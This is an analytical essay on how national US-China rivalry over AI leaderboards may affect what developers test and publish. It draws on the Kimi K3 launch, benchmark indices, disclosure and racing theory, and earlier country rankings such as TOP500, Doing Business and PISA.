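# How national competition over AI leaderboards affects what developers test and report

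## How benchmark scores came to be read as a contest between countries

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. The tasks may be physics exam questions, bugs to fix in a large program, or research that takes hours of searching the web. A leaderboard publicly ranks models by their score on one benchmark or a combination of several. Researchers use both to follow progress, customers use them to choose a product, and developers use them to advertise. Since early 2025, politicians and journalists have also used them to judge which countries are ahead, above all in comparisons between the United States and China. National framing means presenting a model's score or rank as evidence of how its country compares with another.

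The practice matters beyond headlines if it changes what companies do. A developer that expects ministers to read its scores as a national result might run different tests or withhold a poor result. It might also do the same for commercial reasons, since companies like to show customers their best numbers wherever they are based. The main difficulty in studying the subject is telling these two motives apart.

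### From a test to a headline

In July 2026, a company's test results led to a statement about nations in about a day. On 16 July, Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, launched its model Kimi K3 with a release announcement, the blog post or press release that introduces a new model. K3 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it; Moonshot put the parameters online eleven days later. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) has a 35-row table comparing K3's benchmark results with those of five other models. Eight rows cover coding, twelve cover "agentic" work (tasks in which the model takes many steps using tools and documents), three cover reasoning and knowledge, and twelve cover vision.

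Moonshot had to make choices for each row. On most of the coding rows, it ran K3 in its own harness, the software that gives a model files and tools for a task. Some of the rivals' scores came from Moonshot's tests, others from public leaderboards or the rivals' own announcements. Three of the 35 benchmarks were Moonshot's own. Moonshot disclosed all this in footnotes. On one coding benchmark, DeepSWE, it reported K3's score both in its own harness (67.5) and in the one the public leaderboard uses (67.3), so the choice of harness hardly mattered on that benchmark. Testing by a model's own developer is called first-party evaluation, as opposed to third-party evaluation by someone else.

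Moonshot wrote in its announcement that its K3 model "still trails" Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol, the strongest models then on sale from the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI. It did not mention China or the United States.

The outside rankings arrived almost at once. K3 took first place for front-end coding, the building of web pages and other things a user sees, on the leaderboard of a company called Arena. Artificial Analysis, an independent evaluator, gave it 57 on its index, third in the world, as China Daily's *Kimi K3 gets high evaluation scores* (2026) recorded. On 17 July came Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Axios led with the front-end coding result, and added that K3 stood ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's broader text ranking while costing 40 percent less. Those are real achievements. They are also some way short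 of the headline: in Moonshot's own table K3 beats Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 rows, by the count of a pseudonymous analyst, scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

### What the leaderboards measure

Arena ranks models by human preference. A visitor sets a task, sees answers from two models without knowing which model wrote each, and votes for the better one. A statistical procedure turns the votes into ratings, and the difference between two models' ratings gives the predicted share of votes one would win against the other. Arena keeps a separate ranking for each kind of work, so a model can lead one ranking but not another. Votes reflect what people like after a short look, which is a fair test of a web page but a poorer test of a long proof.

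Composite indices combine many benchmarks into one number. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index runs from 0 to 100 and uses weights that the company sets. According to scaling01, agentic tasks and short coding problems make up 58 percent of the weight, so the index measures everyday usefulness better than general ability.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, borrows a method from educational testing, item response theory. It assumes that each model has a single underlying capability C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is then

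score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent, and the slope is how sharply scores rise around that point. Epoch fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best reproduce the recorded scores, so a model does not need a score on every benchmark. The method also gives less weight to tests that no longer distinguish the leading models. One example is GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions on which K3, Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol all scored between 92 and 95 percent in Moonshot's table.

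The measured gap between countries depends on which index is used. Analysts often express it as a capability lag, the number of months since the leading country's best models performed as well as the trailing country's best model does now. scaling01 put K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the American frontier on the Artificial Analysis index, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's scale, using a preliminary estimate of K3's Epoch score.

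Governments also run test suites, and the most relevant here are those of the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the department renamed in autumn 2026. Both include a model's country of origin in their measurements from the start. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, in November 2025, it described the model as the most capable from any developer in the People's Republic of China, though still behind the leading American ones. In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly assessed K3's ability to attack computer systems, and their chart has one trend line for American models and one for Chinese models.

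That joint assessment also helps to separate two things that a single rank can blur. A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do. A safety evaluation is a test of whether a model behaves harmfully, resists misuse or has dangerous abilities. The two overlap in the dangerous-capability evaluation, which measures an ability that could cause serious harm. UK AISI and CAISI set K3 to write working attacks on V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and K3 scored 32 percent. In none of the 41 tasks did it gain the power to run any code it liked, which the strongest models managed in 20 on average. As a capability result, that is a Chinese model well behind. The testers' other finding concerned behaviour: K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A country's commentators might regret the first result and its security officials welcome it, while the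 second is bad news whoever is ahead. (For the comparison the testers switched off the safeguards on closed American models, so it measures ability and not what an ordinary user could get those models to do.)

Moonshot's launch table includes no safety test. As scaling01 pointed out, it also lacks a test of very long documents and any serious mathematics. The announcement warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous, which is a safety matter by most definitions, but gives no score for this risk. A test's absence from the launch table is weak evidence that nobody ran it, because many developers also publish a model card, or system card, a technical document that reports a model's tests, limits and risks. Moonshot promised more on its evaluations in a technical report.

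### How the national reading took hold

Leaderboards grouped models by country before most politicians took an interest. In November 2024 SuperCLUE, a Chinese evaluation organisation, published a report comparing domestic and international models. It put the gap between them at 8.19 percent after OpenAI released o1-preview, a model built to reason at length. SuperCLUE also said that Chinese open models led the world. The Jamestown Foundation's *AI Leadership Depends on What is Measured* explained that both statements could be true because Chinese models did best among small systems that can run on a phone, while foreign models did best in hard reasoning and agentic work.

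DeepSeek R1 brought the comparison to presidential attention. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released the model in January 2025, American technology shares lost about a trillion dollars in value, a figure still cited in coverage such as Gul (2026), *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, used a comparison of two companies' models to estimate the gap between their countries, as many others have done since. In Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*, he judged R1 roughly equal to OpenAI's o1, noted that o1 was about four months old, and concluded that the United States led by three to six months. In Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*, he said that winning the race would keep the United States the dominant power of the century.

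American developers were using similar language by then. In March 2025 they sent the US government their views on its planned AI Action Plan. The legal scholar Abiri (2025) quotes two of the submissions in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Google said policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. Abiri reads such passages as an argument against regulation, and a company asking for lighter rules has an obvious reason to invoke a foreign rival. The submissions are good evidence that developers use national framing when they address a government, but they don't show what the same companies test or how they write for customers.

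Not everyone in Washington judged the race by benchmarks. In Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025), Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, said "the metric is market share", meaning the share of the world that runs on American chips, models and applications. Still, people continued to measure the gap in months. When PolitiFact examined Donald Trump's statement in January 2026 that the United States led China by a lot, experts said China was just months behind.

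In April 2026 the Stanford AI Index, a widely read annual survey, gave people who saw benchmark scores as a contest between countries an academic source to cite. *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported the survey's central comparison, which used Arena ratings. The best American model led the best Chinese one by more than 300 points in May 2023, but by only 39 points, or 2.7 percent, in March 2026. A 39-point lead means that voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56 times in 100. The percentage is harder to interpret because the rating scale's zero point is arbitrary. The same month, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's newest model was about eight months behind the leading American models. The two organizations assessed different Chinese models using different methods, so both could be right, but a reader could conclude from the first that the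 race was tied and from the second that the United States was well ahead.

American officials and Chinese state media then both cited K3's results. Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, called its first place on Arena's front-end coding board "concerning". According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), he blamed bans on data centres and proposals for federal approval of new models, and added, "This is how you lose the AI race". Three days later People's Daily carried an editorial from the Global Times, a newspaper in the same state-owned group, as *Why have China's large AI models taken the world by storm* (2026). The editorial opened with K3's first place and quoted the Axios headline. But the editors denied that China had reached "comprehensive superiority", and suspected that talk of an American defeat might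 serve as a pretext for tighter chip embargoes.

Sacks, an American official, played up the Chinese result to argue against regulation, while the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, played part of it down to argue against export controls. National framing does not always mean boasting, though Chinese state media did that too. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reported K3's third place on the Artificial Analysis index, behind two American models, as part of a story about China remaking the field.

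Some observers doubted the scores. American companies accused Moonshot of distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Giulia Neaher, an analyst at the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, played down distillation's part in K3's success. But in DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), she compared the method to schools that teach pupils to pass tests without understanding the subject. Evaluators can partly address a related problem, training on the test questions themselves, by using held-out benchmarks, whose tasks are not public.

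### Where the two countries stand in late 2026

By mid-September, K3 had dropped from third to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the US-China gap had shrunk from about 9 percent in May to around 3 percent, the lowest on record, after DeepSeek released its V4.1 Flash model. The article also quoted Chinese experts on what their country still lacked, including high-end chips and demanding reasoning.

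By early December, American models held a sizable lead. On 27 November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a Chinese lag of up to nine months. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 11 to 12 points below the top closed models on the Artificial Analysis index. EconoTimes based its headline, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), on a different measure, on which Kimi had caught up with an older American model. On 6 December, a Chinese technology site ran TMTPost's *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models ahead again?"). China's strength lies more in how many capable developers it has. Gul counts dozens of them, compared with three American champions at the frontier.

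None of this shows that a developer changed a test or withheld a result for its country's sake. Moonshot had clear commercial reasons to show K3 at its best, since China Daily reported in the week of the launch that the company was seeking shareholders' approval to list its shares in Hong Kong. The closest thing to evidence of a national motive is an Associated Press report, carried by Newsday (2026), that the launch's timing, shortly before President Xi Jinping opened China's main AI conference, was probably no coincidence. That inference is only about the launch date and doesn't explain the contents of the table.

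National competition could affect developers' work at any of three stages. It could affect what they test, including whether they look for dangerous abilities at all. It could affect what they publish through selective reporting, which means leaving out some results because of how they look. It could also affect how they present published results, including which rivals they list in the table and whether they put a country's name beside the score.

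## What theory predicts when a rank carries national prestige

Economists and sociologists had worked out much of what to expect before anyone ranked language models. Research on rankings explains why a developer might run different tests once its rank matters, and the economics of disclosure covers which results it publishes. In more speculative work on technology races, researchers examine whether fear of a rival makes developers cut precautions, including safety tests. All of this theory applies equally to competitors within one country.

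### Reacting to a ranking one distrusts

The British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in the 1970s, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. Goodhart's law is usually quoted as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The American psychologist Donald Campbell similarly argued that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the stronger the temptation to corrupt it and the more it distorts the work it should be monitoring.

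Sociologists call it reactivity when people change their behaviour because someone is measuring them. *Rating the Rankings* (Espeland and Sauder, 2009) describes how American universities respond to the annual tables in U.S. News & World Report. Most educators criticise the tables' methods and resent their influence, but they respond anyway because applicants, alumni and employers notice a change of rank. A university can therefore act on a ranking it doesn't believe in, as long as it thinks other people believe in it.

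The same goes for an AI developer. If an index counts coding and agentic tasks but no safety evaluations, a developer with fixed staff and chips can gain rank by moving them towards coding, and it loses no rank by skipping a safety test. National prestige increases the reward because ministers, who control export licences, research money and data centre permits, also act on the rank. But a developer that already chases rank to attract customers may have little left to change.

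Some of this reaction is harmless, since a team that wants a better coding score may well build a model that codes better. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, measured a case in which the gain was mostly confined to the test. They studied Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, and trained a model on mixtures containing more and more data from its users. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test set that resembles Arena's own questions, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Other tasks showed limited benefit. (Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a Canadian developer that competes on the leaderboard.)

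### Why silence ought to count as bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may say nothing or be vague, but may not lie. A seller with 100 apples will say so on the label. Buyers can therefore infer that a box without a label holds at most 99, which gives a seller with 99 a reason to label the box too. This continues down until only an empty box has no label. Economists call this unravelling, and Grossman showed that it happens even when the seller is a monopolist.

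Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, extended the argument to a salesman with many pieces of data, who can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. The buyer assumes that whatever is missing is as bad as it could be, so the salesman does best to reveal everything. If the same reasoning held for AI, a developer would gain nothing by leaving a well-known mathematics benchmark out of its launch table, yet developers do report results selectively.

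The first theoretical question in Dranove and Jin's 2010 review, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, is why unravelling fails. Three of the conditions that unravelling requires look doubtful for AI benchmarks.

The audience must know that the test took place. Milgrom assumed that a buyer can check even the claim "I have reported everything I know", and left the case where the buyer cannot for others to explore. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers a theory of why managers withhold what they know, in which a manager with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one who has no news. As an illustration, suppose that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, that half of all developers have run a test, and that each wants readers to think as well of its model as possible. Readers who see no score will guess about 41, so a developer that ran the test will publish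 a score above 41 and withhold one below it. If nine developers in ten have run the test, the cut-off falls to 24. A public list of who ran which tests would therefore lead developers to publish many poor scores, even if nobody could compel them to.

Publishing must also cost little. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory with verified evidence that its AI is dangerous. A warning lets defenders repair vulnerable software, which benefits the laboratory too. But dangerous findings turn up more often in advanced projects, so a competitor may conclude that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research. If the cost of preparing a report can be anything from 0 to C with equal likelihood, the share of such findings that the laboratory publishes is

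share published = (b − Kx) / C

where b is its benefit from a warning, x is the probability that the warning makes the competitor accelerate, and K is what it loses in that case. An advanced laboratory has more of a lead to lose, so its K is larger. Take b = 4, C = 20 and x = 0.5. A laboratory with K = 2 publishes 15 percent of its findings, while an advanced one with K = 6 publishes only 5 percent.

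Over a wide range of parameter values in Ding's model, paying laboratories to publish produces more warnings but also makes the competitor more likely to accelerate after each one. The competitors in the model are companies, and national rivalry would matter only if it changed the parameter values. A government that rewarded its own developers for catching up with the foreign developer in the lead would make acceleration more likely, and therefore warnings rarer.

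Finally, readers must be sceptical enough about what they aren't shown. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a game in which one player holds private information and chooses whether to show it to another. The informed players showed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was withheld unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Political and commercial audiences may differ most in the feedback they get, because a minister who cites a model's rank in a speech may never find out whether the model works, whereas a company that buys access to it finds out within weeks.

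### Five good results out of twenty

Launch tables are short and readers have limited attention. Milgrom shows that if a buyer can take in only k results, reporting the k most favourable is an optimal strategy for the seller. A rational buyer therefore assumes that each missing result is no better than the worst one reported. A reader who does not assume this can wrongly infer a lead from the table.

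Suppose a developer compares its model with an exactly equal rival on 20 benchmarks. Any measured difference comes only from chance, in the choice of test questions and in the models' answers. If these differences follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the developer publishes the five benchmarks on which its model did best against the rival, its table will on average show a lead of about 2.4 points.

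The best five of 20 results are the top quarter, which in a bell curve averages about 1.27 standard deviations above the centre. With only 20 results the average is slightly lower, at 1.21, which is a lead of 2.4 points when the standard deviation is 2 points. The best single result will typically be a lead of 3.7 points and the fifth best a lead of 1.5. The other 15 results average a deficit of 0.8 points, so the average of all 20 is zero.

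Every number in that table is accurate. The rival could take the same 20 results, publish its own best five and also report a lead of 2.4 points, so newspapers in two countries could each announce a win from the same data. Readers can't easily correct for the selection, because the right discount depends on how many tests the developer ran. The best five of ten would show a lead of about 1.5 points and the best five of 40 about 3.2, but the published table would have five rows in each case. These figures assume that chance errors on different benchmarks are independent, and the effect is smaller where benchmarks resemble one another.

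Choosing among versions of a model has the same effect as choosing among tests. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to Arena under different names. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. A developer that kept only the better score would have gained 17 points by luck. That is sizable next to the 39 points that separated the best American and Chinese models in the Stanford comparison of March 2026. These errors do shrink as a model collects more votes.

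### Racing and precaution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) offers a simple model of how a race might affect safety. In the model, n teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

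Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. By cutting its safety by a small amount ε, a team raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ / (e × n)

or at full safety, if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. If enmity falls to 0.5, both teams take every precaution. If there are five teams at full enmity, the risk is 80 percent.

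National framing could raise e, the level of enmity, if politicians persuade a developer that losing to a foreign company would be a calamity. It could also act through the information that leaderboards provide. When the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader takes fewer safety precautions if its lead over the runner-up is narrow. For the two teams at full enmity, this knowledge raises the risk from one half to two thirds. If the model is right, news that China is two months behind is more dangerous than news that it is two years behind, whether or not the news is accurate.

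Critics have questioned several of the model's assumptions, including that whoever finishes first wins the whole prize. Abiri argues that no lead will last because AI capabilities spread so fast: the gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. Another assumption is that every precaution slows a team down. In *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one reader replied that teams may need some safety for their systems to be effective at all. An unreliable product is hard to sell, and a good safety test can find faults early.

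*AI race*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that people who learn from the model that ignorance about rivals is safer may become secretive, which makes trust between rivals harder to build. It also warns that leaders who talk of a winner-take-all race may worsen the conflict they describe.

The model's larger limitation for studying testing is that it includes neither tests nor publication, and represents safety as a single number. It implies fewer safety evaluations only where these delay a launch or take staff away from capability work. Developers in a fierce race would probably still run a two-day automated test, but might skip an evaluation that takes outside specialists two months.

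### Three explanations and how to tell them apart

National framing could distort testing and reporting because it makes government officials part of the audience for scores. Officials can offer developers things that customers can't, such as chips, contracts and relief from regulation, but they can rarely check a score themselves. They should therefore believe an inflated result for longer than buyers would. Prestige may also make domestic journalists and academics hesitate to criticize a national success, which would weaken the usual check on inflated results. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw has an extra reason not to report it when the finding would embarrass its country or alert a foreign rival.

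A simpler explanation is that commercial competition is enough to make developers test and report selectively. Neither Grossman's model of an apple seller nor Armstrong and colleagues' model of competing teams depends on nationality. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) treats selective disclosure as a general problem of relying on developers' own information and doesn't mention rival states. Singh and colleagues found that the heaviest users of private testing on Arena were Meta, Google and Amazon, three American companies that compete with one another. In Abiri's view, even the patriotic language persists partly because it serves companies that want less oversight.

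National rivalry may also improve what the public knows. Milgrom asked how well an adversary system, such as a courtroom, informs the people who have to decide. A rival has a strong reason to run a test that a developer left out and to publish the result. Open-weight models make this easy. The British and American testers who examined Kimi K3 published a finding about its safeguards, which Moonshot's launch table did not cover. Rivalry works less well on closed models, and it gives neither side a reason to publish a weakness that both share.

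These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead one to expect different things.

| Evidence | National framing distorts | Commerce is enough | Rivalry informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals in a launch table | Foreign models displace domestic ones that customers are more likely to buy | The likeliest alternatives for customers, from any country | Foreign models, with methods that the other side can repeat |
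| Timing of changes | After summits, export rules or speeches, with no product to sell | Around launches, price cuts and share sales | After foreign testers publish a finding |
| Risk findings | Testers publish on foreign models but withhold the same test of domestic ones | Developers play down their own risks and publicise any competitor's | Neutral testers confirm the findings, and developers fix the faults |
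| Developers in countries outside the contest | They report more evenly | They report just as selectively | They face fewer outside checks |

Each sign can also have an explanation unrelated to national prestige. A Chinese developer may compare its model with American ones because those are the best on sale. A government centre may publish more about foreign open-weight models because it can download them freely, while it tests domestic closed models under agreements that keep the results private. Timing is especially hard to interpret, since a launch like K3's can suit both a political date and a share sale.

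Comparisons that hold the commercial motive fixed would be more convincing. If one company reports the same model's results differently to officials and to customers, the difference can't come from the model. If a company changes which foreign rivals it compares itself with after a new export rule, while its customers and competitors stay the same, commerce is a poor explanation for the change. For a government tester, the equivalent is to check which results it publishes after running the same test on domestic and foreign models of similar ability.

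## What happened with earlier rankings of countries

Governments were competing over international rankings long before anyone tested a language model. People treated numbers on supercomputers, business regulation and school tests as judgments of a country, and scientists, auditors and journalists have since learned a good deal about how those numbers were produced.

### Supercomputers: the machines that left the list

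The TOP500 list has ranked the world's 500 fastest supercomputers twice a year since 1993. To get a place, an operator runs a test called Linpack and submits the result, according to South China Morning Post's *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500*. In the test, the machine solves a very large set of simultaneous equations. Solving n equations takes about 2n³/3 arithmetic operations, and the score is that number divided by the seconds taken.

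According to Dongarra (2026), in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*, the Chinese machine LineShine, which now leads the list, solved 37.6 million equations at 2.198 exaflops (2.198 × 10¹⁸ operations a second). That implies the run took about four and a half hours on the whole machine, and no outsider can repeat it without the operator's permission.

Jack Dongarra, an American computer scientist, co-founded the TOP500 list of supercomputers. In the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China has more supercomputer power than any other country*, he recalls that a place in the top ten was "seen as a trophy a country had to boast about". China led 11 of the 20 lists published from 2010 to 2019, according to Global Times' *Supercomputing becoming a 'covert war?'* (2024). In November 2019, the list included 227 machines in China and 118 in the United States, but the American machines had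 more computing power in total.

China's count on the TOP500 list then fell sharply. The later figures below come from insideHPC's *At ISC 2024* (2024), TOP500's *El Capitan achieves top spot, Frontier and Aurora follow behind*, and Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026).

| List | Machines in China | Machines in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 227 | 118 |
| November 2023 | 104 | 161 |
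| May 2024 | 80 | 168 |
| November 2024 | 63 | 173 |
| June 2026 | 30 | 162 |

The decline was gradual because faster machines push only the slowest ones off each new edition of the list. A country that submits nothing new therefore loses places every six months.

Accounts differ on when the submissions stopped. insideHPC (2025) gives 2017, which can't be right for the country as a whole, given the 2019 count. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* gives around 2021, and *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026), a Reuters report in The Standard, gives 2023. The last two dates are probably both right, but for different machines, with the fastest missing by 2021 and submissions of ordinary commercial ones also stopped by 2023.

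Outsiders know about the missing machines mainly because Chinese scientists published research done on them. The Next Platform reported that two of them had passed one exaflop on Linpack in March 2021, over a year before an American machine, Frontier, became the first on the list to do so. But in *US guru says China's supercomputer power may exceed all countries*, Dongarra, back from a workshop in Beijing, told Ling that the operators had not run the benchmarks. So it is unclear whether China skipped the test or ran it and kept the results private, and the machines would be missing from the list in either case.

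The usual explanation for the end of Chinese submissions to the supercomputer list is fear of American sanctions. In April 2021 the US Commerce Department put seven Chinese supercomputing organisations on its Entity List, an export blacklist, with a presumption that it would refuse licences to supply them (Federal Register, 2021). It added 13 more Chinese entities in October 2023. An unnamed Chinese scientist quoted in the South China Morning Post's *China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place* blamed "trade frictions". The Global Times argued more bluntly that companies that do well on the list risk being blacklisted.

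A Chinese state newspaper has a motive to blame Washington, but Dongarra has speculated similarly, and he has said for years that Chinese researchers told him they weren't permitted to submit. insideHPC noted that China's own list of its top 100 machines also omits the exascale ones. That omission looks more like concealment than a boycott of a foreign organisation.

Still, sanctions don't always stop a country from submitting its machines to a ranking. In 2015 the United States blocked sales of Intel chips to the centres behind Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest computer. China responded with Sunway TaihuLight, built on Chinese processors, and submitted it in 2016, taking first place again.

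Part of the later fall in numbers may also be real. DIGITIMES linked it to the blacklisting in March 2023 of Inspur, a large Chinese manufacturer of these machines. American companies also stay off the list, though they have no sanctions to fear. Most of the big cloud companies don't submit their AI supercomputers. Research by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, cited by Reuters, found that one unlisted machine, xAI's Colossus, was probably already more powerful than the top American machine on the list.

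With those qualifications, this is a case of national rivalry leading to silence, and experts interpreted the silence in the opposite way to what one part of disclosure theory predicts. Grossman's buyers assume that an unlabelled box holds few apples, but the experts assumed that the unlisted machines were very fast, and Dongarra suggested that China might have more supercomputing power than any other country. Grossman's seller always gains when buyers believe the box holds more apples. A Chinese centre that expected to lose its supply of chips if it ranked high had a reason to hide a good result, so observers could not treat silence as bad news.

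China returned to the top of the TOP500 list in June 2026. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reported that the new machine was about 20 percent faster than the American El Capitan. The Shenzhen centre that houses LineShine was one of the seven organisations blacklisted in 2021. LineShine uses Chinese processors, so the United States has few supplies left to cut off, and Tom's Hardware suggested this as one reason China was willing to submit the machine. Jimmy Goodrich, a researcher at the University of California, thought China wanted to persuade the world that export controls are useless.

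The disclosure was still selective. According to Dongarra's report, the processor's exact model, manufacturer and fabrication process are not stated. In November TOP500 said nobody had reported another big system from China. LineShine came only fourth, with less than half of El Capitan's score, on a test using lower-precision arithmetic, which is closer to AI work. To its credit, the centre submitted that result too.

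### Doing Business: reforms, then altered data

The World Bank began publishing its annual Doing Business report in 2003. The report ranked 190 countries on business regulation, including permits, taxes and property rights, according to BusinessWorld's *WB investigates irregularities in Doing Business report data*. The Bank's own staff compiled the scores, mostly from questionnaires that local lawyers, accountants and other specialists filled in, whereas companies and research centres supply the results in the TOP500.

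There is good evidence that governments responded to the ranking. In *The Power of Ranking* (2019), Rush Doshi, Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons compared states' regulatory changes over time, tested experimentally whether the ranks influenced American portfolio managers, and followed India's campaign to climb the table. They found that states changed regulations, and some reorganised their bureaucracies, in response to being publicly ranked. India rose from 142nd place in the 2015 edition to 63rd in the 2020 edition.

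In *How Business is Done in the Developing World* (2015), Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett compared Doing Business with the World Bank's surveys of firms. Doing Business estimated how long a procedure, such as getting a construction permit, would take if firms followed the law, while the surveys asked managers how long it had taken them. The estimates were a poor guide to firms' experience because, where enforcement is weak, many firms get things done by making deals with officials. A government could therefore raise its ranking by shortening a procedure on paper, with little change for the businesses that had never followed it.

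The report ended because of problems inside the Bank. Employees complained of "undue pressure" from management to alter ratings, according to ThePrint. The Bank announced the irregularities in August 2020 and completed a review that December. The corrected data put China 85th in the 2018 edition instead of 78th, and Saudi Arabia was no longer the most improved economy in the 2020 edition. The scores of the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan also needed correction. Not all the errors favored the countries involved, since Azerbaijan should have ranked higher than it did.

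The Bank then hired a law firm, WilmerHale. Its September 2021 report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), linked the changes for China to a period when the Bank was seeking more capital from its member governments and China's support mattered. According to the summary in niepelt.ch's *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*, staff first looked for other ways to raise China's rank, such as including Hong Kong's data, then altered three indicators: starting a business, legal rights in getting credit, and paying taxes. China's total score rose by less than one point out of 100, which was enough to move it up seven places because many countries had similar scores.

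The lawyers alleged that Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, became directly involved. She disagreed "fundamentally" with their findings about her role. By then she was running the International Monetary Fund, whose board reviewed the matter and found that the evidence did not conclusively show she had acted improperly.

The World Bank discontinued Doing Business the day after the lawyers' report, according to The Kathmandu Post's *World Bank Group suspends Doing Business report* (2021). The replacement, Business Ready, surveys firms as well as specialists and doesn't give countries an overall rank.

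### PISA: which pupils stood for China

PISA is a test of 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Each participating government or region administers it to a sample of schools under international rules. Mainland China has never taken part as a whole. The results appeared under the names of the regions that did, but newspapers often reported them as China's.

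| Year | Mainland regions in the results | Reading | Mathematics | Science | Rank in reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Shanghai | 556 | 600 | 575 | 1 |
| 2012 | Shanghai | 570 | 613 | 580 | 1 |
| 2015 | Beijing, Shanghai, Jiangsu, Guangdong | 494 | 531 | 518 | 27 |
| 2018 | Beijing, Shanghai, Jiangsu, Zhejiang | 555 | 591 | 590 | 1 |

Shanghai, a rich city with under 2 percent of China's people, came first in every subject in the 2009 PISA tests, and the American education secretary, Arne Duncan, called the results a wake-up call. Pupils in other Chinese provinces had taken the same tests, but Shanghai's were the only mainland scores the OECD published. Tom Loveless, an education researcher at the Brookings Institution, criticised the OECD for this in *PISA's China Problem* (2013). He also argued that Shanghai's residence rules kept many migrants' children out of its high schools,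 and so out of the tests, but the OECD defended its sample.

The fall to 27th place and the return to first came with a change in the regions tested. Between 2015 and 2018, Zhejiang, a prosperous coastal province, replaced the much larger Guangdong. That swap could explain the whole 61-point rise in reading only if Guangdong had scored about 420 in 2015, more than 70 points below the OECD average. This estimate assumes that the other three regions had already scored 555 that year and that each region counts in proportion to its population, which makes Guangdong a little under half of the total. A score of 420 is possible but low for a fairly rich province, so the sampled schools may also have differed in other ways, or pupils may have improved.

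None of this shows that officials chose the regions to get a high ranking. Shanghai had experienced test administrators and an education department carrying out reforms, which are ordinary reasons for a city to take part first. When the OECD published the 2018 results in December 2019, it wrote that the four regions were far from representing China as a whole, although more than 180 million people lived in them. Despite this caveat, headlines still reported that Chinese pupils had outperformed the rest of the world.

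### Rankings that brought some improvement

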